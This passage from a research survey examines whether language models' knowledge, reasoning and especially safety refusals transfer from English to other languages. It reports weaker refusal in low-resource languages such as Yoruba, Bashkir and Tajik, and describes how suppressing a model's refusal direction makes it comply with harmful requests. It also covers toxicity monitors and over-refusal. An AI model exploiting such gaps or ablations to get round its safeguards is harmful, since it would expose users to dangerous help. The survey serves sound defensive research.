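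This measure tests how well a model predicts text in general, not how well it recalls in French the facts it learned in English. A bilingual model also has to fit two languages into the same parameters, which may cancel out some of the benefit of sharing. A fairer tokenizer raised scores on one test of factual recall by about 7 points, but the models may have learned more facts directly in each language.

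The consistency of answers between languages varied little during training. In the German and French models, it reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion of the 30 billion training tokens and then hardly changed. In the Arabic and Chinese models, it rose by only 0.04 to 0.07, although accuracy improved substantially. This resembles the early separation in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*. The alignment result fits that account less well, because a tokenizer with more whole German words should make German easier to distinguish from English and so reduce sharing.

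Similar representations therefore don't guarantee transfer. Two states can also be similar because they share something other than the answer. Wang and colleagues found that, around layers 9 to 12 of Llama-2, the state for a question about Canada's capital was almost as similar to the state for a question about Spain's capital in another language as to the state for its own translation. At those layers the states shared the relation "capital of", but the model had not yet retrieved either city.

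### Hidden and written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The language of this text need not reflect what happens in the hidden states, and a model may find the answer before writing it down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this in 11 languages with three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The models solved school mathematics problems and wrote their reasoning in the language of the problem. The researchers then varied how much of that reasoning the models saw, from none to all of it in steps of 10%, and made them answer immediately.

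A right answer counted as latent reasoning if the number had not yet appeared in the visible text. If a(r) is the share of problems solved with a fraction r of the reasoning, and g(r) is the share of those solutions in which the number is already visible, then the latent reasoning score is:

∫ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr, with r running from 0 to 1

For example, if a model solves half the problems at some cut-off and the number is visible in a fifth of those cases, that cut-off contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

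The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.53 in English, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.30 in Swahili. The Swahili score is lower because the model got fewer problems right. Its average accuracy over all the cut-offs was 75% in English and 38% in Swahili, so the number was not yet visible in about 71% of the right answers in English and about 79% in Swahili. Latent reasoning therefore did not account for a smaller share of the right answers in Swahili.

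Some of these answers may have come from memory. The researchers took problems that the model had solved without written reasoning and changed one number in each. The model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and 47% of the Japanese ones in up to ten tries, again without written reasoning. The old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the changed problems, so these figures overstate memorisation.

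Latent reasoning almost disappeared on competition problems, where its score was 0.06 in English and zero in Swahili. The score also depends on when a model writes down its answer. Nemotron-32B, which often wrote its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning, scored only 0.11 on the English school problems despite being more accurate.

The logit lens showed the right number rising through the layers in much the same way in every language. Hidden states for German and other well-resourced languages were close to the English ones even when the answer was wrong, while those for Swahili were less similar. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of an English-centred path. But the numerals were identical in all 11 languages, so the lens could not show whether the calculation passed through English words.

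Which language a model should write its reasoning in is a separate question. All four models that Takase and Honda tested did best in English, but the experiment varied the language of the problem, so the models may have understood the English problems better. Takase and Honda cite earlier work in which prompting models to think in English improved their scores in other languages. A direct test would keep the problem in Swahili and change only the language of the written reasoning.

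## Does safety behaviour learned in one language carry over to others?

Facts that a model learned in English often fail to reach its other languages, even when its internal representations look alike. The same problem could affect safety training, which developers do largely in English. The hope that this training protects speakers of every language depends on three assumptions:

1. The model represents harm with features that respond to the same meaning in many languages.
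2. Safety training in English connects those features to refusal.
3. A harmful request in another language activates the features strongly enough to set off a refusal.

Safety behaviour learned in English can fail to carry over to other languages for several reasons. A model that handles Yoruba poorly may not detect that a request is harmful. Safety training in English may tie refusal to English words and phrasing instead of to their meaning. Or the model may detect the harm in a Swahili request, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

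### Toxic text in 17 languages

The best early evidence for transfer concerns toxic text, not refusal. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. The training made the non-toxic continuation more likely relative to the toxic one. The researchers then gave the models prompts that tend to elicit toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic:

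| Model | Before training | After training in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of their parameters.

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at single neurons in mGPT. A feed-forward layer adds this sum to the residual stream:

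Σ aⱼwⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activity of neuron j, and wⱼ is the vector that the neuron adds when it is active. The researchers trained a classifier on English comments to find a direction for toxicity, then picked the 100 neurons whose vectors were closest to that direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

Toxic prompts in many languages activated these neurons, and the neurons' vectors promoted words with related meanings in several languages. Turning down all 36, out of 196,608 neurons in the model, lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English training had much the same effect because it made the neurons less active in every language. So all three assumptions hold fairly well for toxic text.

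The benefit varied by language, however. Toxicity fell most in languages whose sentences mGPT could best match with their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least training text of the 17 languages. The study included no low-resource languages because the software that scored toxicity didn't support them.

Refusal may also be harder to transfer. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models in English to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly to other languages, even Chinese. A model can avoid toxic text by suppressing the neurons that promote toxic words, but to refuse a request it has to judge what the user wants, often from polite wording, and then give a different kind of answer.

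### How often do models refuse in other languages?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusal in 23 languages, which they grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it. The six low-resource ones, each below 0.1%, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused:

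| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The average for the seven languages in between, such as Arabic and Hindi, was 78.9%. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found a similar gap, with refusal rates falling from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four of those languages.

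Models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests on average in the low-resource languages, so the problem is generally not that they answer at random. Qwen2.5 was an exception in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. In Swahili, it refused 22.9% of harmful requests and 9.0% of harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would therefore have made it look safer in Yoruba than in Swahili.

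The size of the gap also depends on how the answers are judged. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, built the original version of this test, with 14 languages. They translated the answers into English and scored them with a different automatic judge. They found that Gemma-2-9B complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, whereas the figures from Aziz and colleagues imply about 33%. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests based on free writing can confuse unsafe behaviour with basic failures of grammar. A garbled answer may not count as a refusal even though it gives no useful help.

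Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 all came out in 2024 and are small, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to how often the strongest current models refuse.

### The refusal direction

To see why refusal fails, researchers compare a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, at one layer and token position:

r = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests)

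Suppose that harmful requests have an average state of (3, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then r, the difference between them, is (2, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same for both groups, as it would be if it recorded only that the text was in English. Earlier work on English had shown that weakening the direction r made models refuse less and strengthening it made them refuse more.

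Wang and colleagues found that the refusal direction works across languages. When they suppressed the English direction, models complied with far more harmful requests in every other language where they had been reasonably safe. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had nearly the same effect. Strengthening the direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, though Gemma-2's compliance in Yoruba only fell from 58% to 28%. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. These results are good evidence that languages share the last step, from an internal signal to a refusal.

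The researchers blame the remaining failures on an earlier step. They argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so the signal is often too ambiguous to trigger a refusal. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when states are close to others in their own group and far from the other group. The results for Llama-3.1-8B don't fit this explanation very well:

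| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |

Yoruba has the second-best separation and by far the worst safety. The same reversal between Yoruba and German appears in Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba has a high silhouette score because its harmful requests form a compact group, even though that group isn't far from the harmless one. If so, the score is a poor measure of what matters for refusal.

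### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They computed one direction v from all ten high-resource languages and gave each request a harmfulness score:

s = h · v

AUC measures how often a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one in the same language. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Most languages scored above 0.85, including some in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. The models had usually distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so a complete lack of understanding can't explain most of the failures to refuse.

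In low-resource languages, however, harmful requests had lower scores. Suppose a model refuses when the score s is above 5, and that in English harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. If the Swahili averages are 4 and −2, the two groups are just as far apart, but the model will answer a typical harmful request because its score is below 5. Consistent with this account, adding v to the hidden states restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of v than high-resource ones.

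They used this to build a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A simple classifier uses the hidden state to predict whether the request is harmful. If it is, the method strengthens v; otherwise it suppresses v to avoid needless refusals. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language, average refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%. Refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%, and accuracy on general knowledge questions hardly changed. Without those examples, the fix still helped Gemma and Qwen but made Llama slightly worse.

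Gemma's remaining failures came mainly from not recognising harm, while Qwen's came mainly from not acting on it. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of these failures. In Qwen, it had detected the harm in 68% of them, and the model still didn't refuse after the researchers strengthened the signal. Better recognition alone would therefore not have fixed most of Qwen's failures.

### Directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

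Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the work by Wang and colleagues, was also the exception. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three more low-resource languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

When a model already complies with 92% of requests, suppressing its refusal direction can't add much. Ivanova therefore measured the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared:

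Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

If compliance rises from 92% to 96%, Δ is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. The English direction had a strong effect in all four languages, with Δ between 0.8 and 1. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well on English (0.93) but barely on Bashkir (0.13). The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English (0.01) and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

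Ivanova concludes that a direction transfers well only if the model is at least partly safe in the language it comes from. That makes sense because the direction, r, is meant to capture what leads to refusal. If the model almost never refuses in Bashkir, the difference between harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their topics. But the paper's claim that directions from the unsafe languages do not reliably work anywhere is too strong. By the paper's own formula, the Tajik direction has a Δ of 0.30 on English and 0.63 on Belarusian.

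The similarity between directions predicted only part of this. At the layer used for the experiments, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one and the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it, which matches their effects on English. But the Bashkir signal was more similar to English in later layers, and the Tajik signal in earlier ones. Comparing directions at one layer can therefore miss a signal present in other layers, though finding it there doesn't mean that the model uses it to refuse.

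Strengthening the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So even a good signal from English leads to refusal less reliably in Bashkir and Tajik.

The experiment used one model and machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir. A bad translation could make a request hard to understand or less harmful, which may explain some of the weak transfer.

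### Literal and culturally phrased requests

A translated English request may also differ from what a speaker of the language would write. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili correct literal translations of harmful questions, then rewrite them with local expressions and settings. They could then test whether safety fails because of the language or because of unfamiliar cultural references.

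They did not intervene in the models. Instead they computed a harmful-minus-harmless difference for English, r_en, and another for each African language, r_ℓ. The retained component is the share of the English difference that the other language reproduces:

retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

With an English difference of (10, 0), three invented languages could give these results:

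| Difference in the other language | Retained component | Cosine with English |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10% | 1.00 |
| (1, 5) | 10% | 0.20 |
| (−1, 5) | −10% | −0.20 |

The first row shows a weak signal in the right direction, and a model could correct the weakness by amplifying the signal. The second shows a much stronger difference that mostly points in a different direction. In the third, harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on the English direction.

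At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained component was below 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. The cosines were also low, mostly between −0.15 and 0.15. The differences in the African languages were still about 30% to 60% as long as the English ones, so they look more like the second and third rows than the first. The main problem seems to be the direction of these differences rather than their length.

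Cultural phrasing made much less difference than language. In Llama, the retained component for Swahili was 27.3% for literal requests and 27.7% for local ones. The differences for the two kinds of request had cosine similarities of 0.95 or more, partly because both were calculated by subtracting the same harmless average.

Aziz and colleagues found that harmfulness is readable in Swahili and Amharic, even though little of the English signal survives in those languages. The two measures can disagree because AUC depends on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. If harmless requests in some language score between 0 and 0.5 and harmful ones between 1 and 1.5, AUC is perfect, even if the gap in English is ten times as wide. This can't explain negative values such as −7.4% for Amharic in Llama, which would normally go with an AUC below 0.5. The choice of requests, layers and reference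 direction must matter there. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer for each model where the direction had the most effect on refusal, while Oppong and colleagues used only English and report the same layer for every model.

The retained component is also a poor guide to how often a model refuses. Oppong and colleagues estimated an average probability of about 1% that models would begin with a standard refusal. Hausa had some of the lowest retained components but the highest probability of refusal, 3.6% for literal requests, compared with 0.2% for Swahili. They also did not test a language such as German, in which Llama is fairly safe. If German also retained only 20% of the English signal, a low score would not mean that a language is unprotected.

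### Can English toxicity features monitor other languages?

A developer could monitor text with a model's internal features even where the model itself doesn't refuse. *Qwen-Scope* tested a very simple monitor of this kind in 13 languages, using sparse autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each feature, the team compared how often it was active in toxic and in clean texts:

Δ = Pr(active | toxic) − Pr(active | clean)

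A feature that is active in 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.65. The monitor uses up to ten of the highest-scoring features at one layer and flags a text if any of them is active. In English, its F1 score was above 0.90, which means it caught most toxic texts and most of the texts it flagged were toxic.

The features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but were weaker in Arabic and Chinese and weakest in Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model, which fits wider evidence that larger models often share more across languages. The features found by searching each language separately overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers.

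Finding new features for each language takes little data. With 10% of the original examples, the monitor kept about 99% of its average performance. But the test covered toxic language, which often contains recognisable words. A calmly worded request for dangerous help may not activate the same features.

### Training the pathways that languages share

The repairs so far adjust a model while it runs, but Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, retrained the parts of the network that support refusal. They first looked for neurons that contribute strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changed the other. They call these links safety pathways, and those found in both English and another language shared pathways.

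On AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests, disabling the shared pathways in Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 31% to 53%. Disabling the same number of random pathways had almost no effect. Before any pathways were disabled, the model also tended to be safer in languages that shared more pathways with English.

For training, the researchers paired harmful requests with refusals in English and translated both into the other languages. They updated only the parameters on the English pathways, including the shared ones, which changed less than 1% of the model. In Llama, the attack success rate on AdvBench-x fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. On MultiJail, a second test, it fell from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali.

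These gains don't all come from choosing the right pathways. The table gives average attack success rates over 12 languages after training different parts of the models:

| Parameters trained | Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 31.9% | 20.9% |
| Random pathways | 9.6% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| English safety pathways | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
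| Small add-on matrices (LoRA) | 2.5% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| The whole model | 8.7% | 8.9% | 0.7% |

In Llama, training random pathways produced most of the improvement, so the multilingual examples mattered more than which pathways were trained. In Gemma, the choice of pathways mattered a lot, although the add-on matrices did just as well on MultiJail.

Two further tests by Miao and colleagues show that safety training can protect a language it doesn't include, at least in a model that was already fairly safe. When the training examples were only in English, the average success rate of attacks on Gemma in five languages fell from 12.3% to 3.9% on MultiJail; it fell to 2.3% when the translations were included. In the other test, they left one language at a time out of the training and tested Gemma on the missing one. Averaged over Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali, attack success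 on MultiJail still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

A model can also score as safer on these tests by refusing too much. XSTest measures this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Refusals on XSTest fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. On ordinary exam questions in several languages, all three models refused less than 1% of the time. These overall rates could hide a higher rate of needless refusals in a language such as Swahili, which models interpret less reliably.

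### Testing and monitoring beyond English

Good safety results in English are weak evidence that a model is safe in Amharic or Tajik. They are better evidence for German or Spanish, where the models in these studies refused almost as reliably as in English. But a model can still be less safe in a language with plenty of training text. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25% of harmful requests in Japanese and 29% in Korean, compared with 1.9% in English.

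Developers therefore need to test both harmful and harmless requests in every language their users speak. Native speakers should check some of the responses, because translation and automatic judges can change the result. In a check of 600 responses, the judge used by Aziz and colleagues agreed with people 92.5% of the time. It mistook answers for refusals more often than the reverse, so the true refusal rates may be lower than reported.

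An internal monitor for harm also needs a threshold that fits each language. A monitor that uses the threshold from high-resource languages could miss many harmful requests in Swahili, even though it ranks them above harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues often improved their classifier with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language. In Gemma, examples from one low-resource language helped almost as much in another, with average F1 scores of 0.912 in the same language and 0.908 across languages. In Llama, the scores were 0.804 and 0.628, so developers can't assume that one calibration works for every language.

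Such a monitor could be useful when a model recognises harm but fails to refuse, because the monitor could block the answer. However, the sharing that makes English safety training useful in other languages also spreads damage. If later training in English weakens the refusal direction, the model may become less safe in many languages at once, and a developer who retests only in English would not know which other languages were affected.

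It is unclear how much of this applies to newer kinds of model, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. Refusal in these models may depend on particular experts. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies refusal in Sarvam-30B, an Indian mixture-of-experts reasoning model, and notes that existing explanations of refusal come almost entirely from English and from models without experts.
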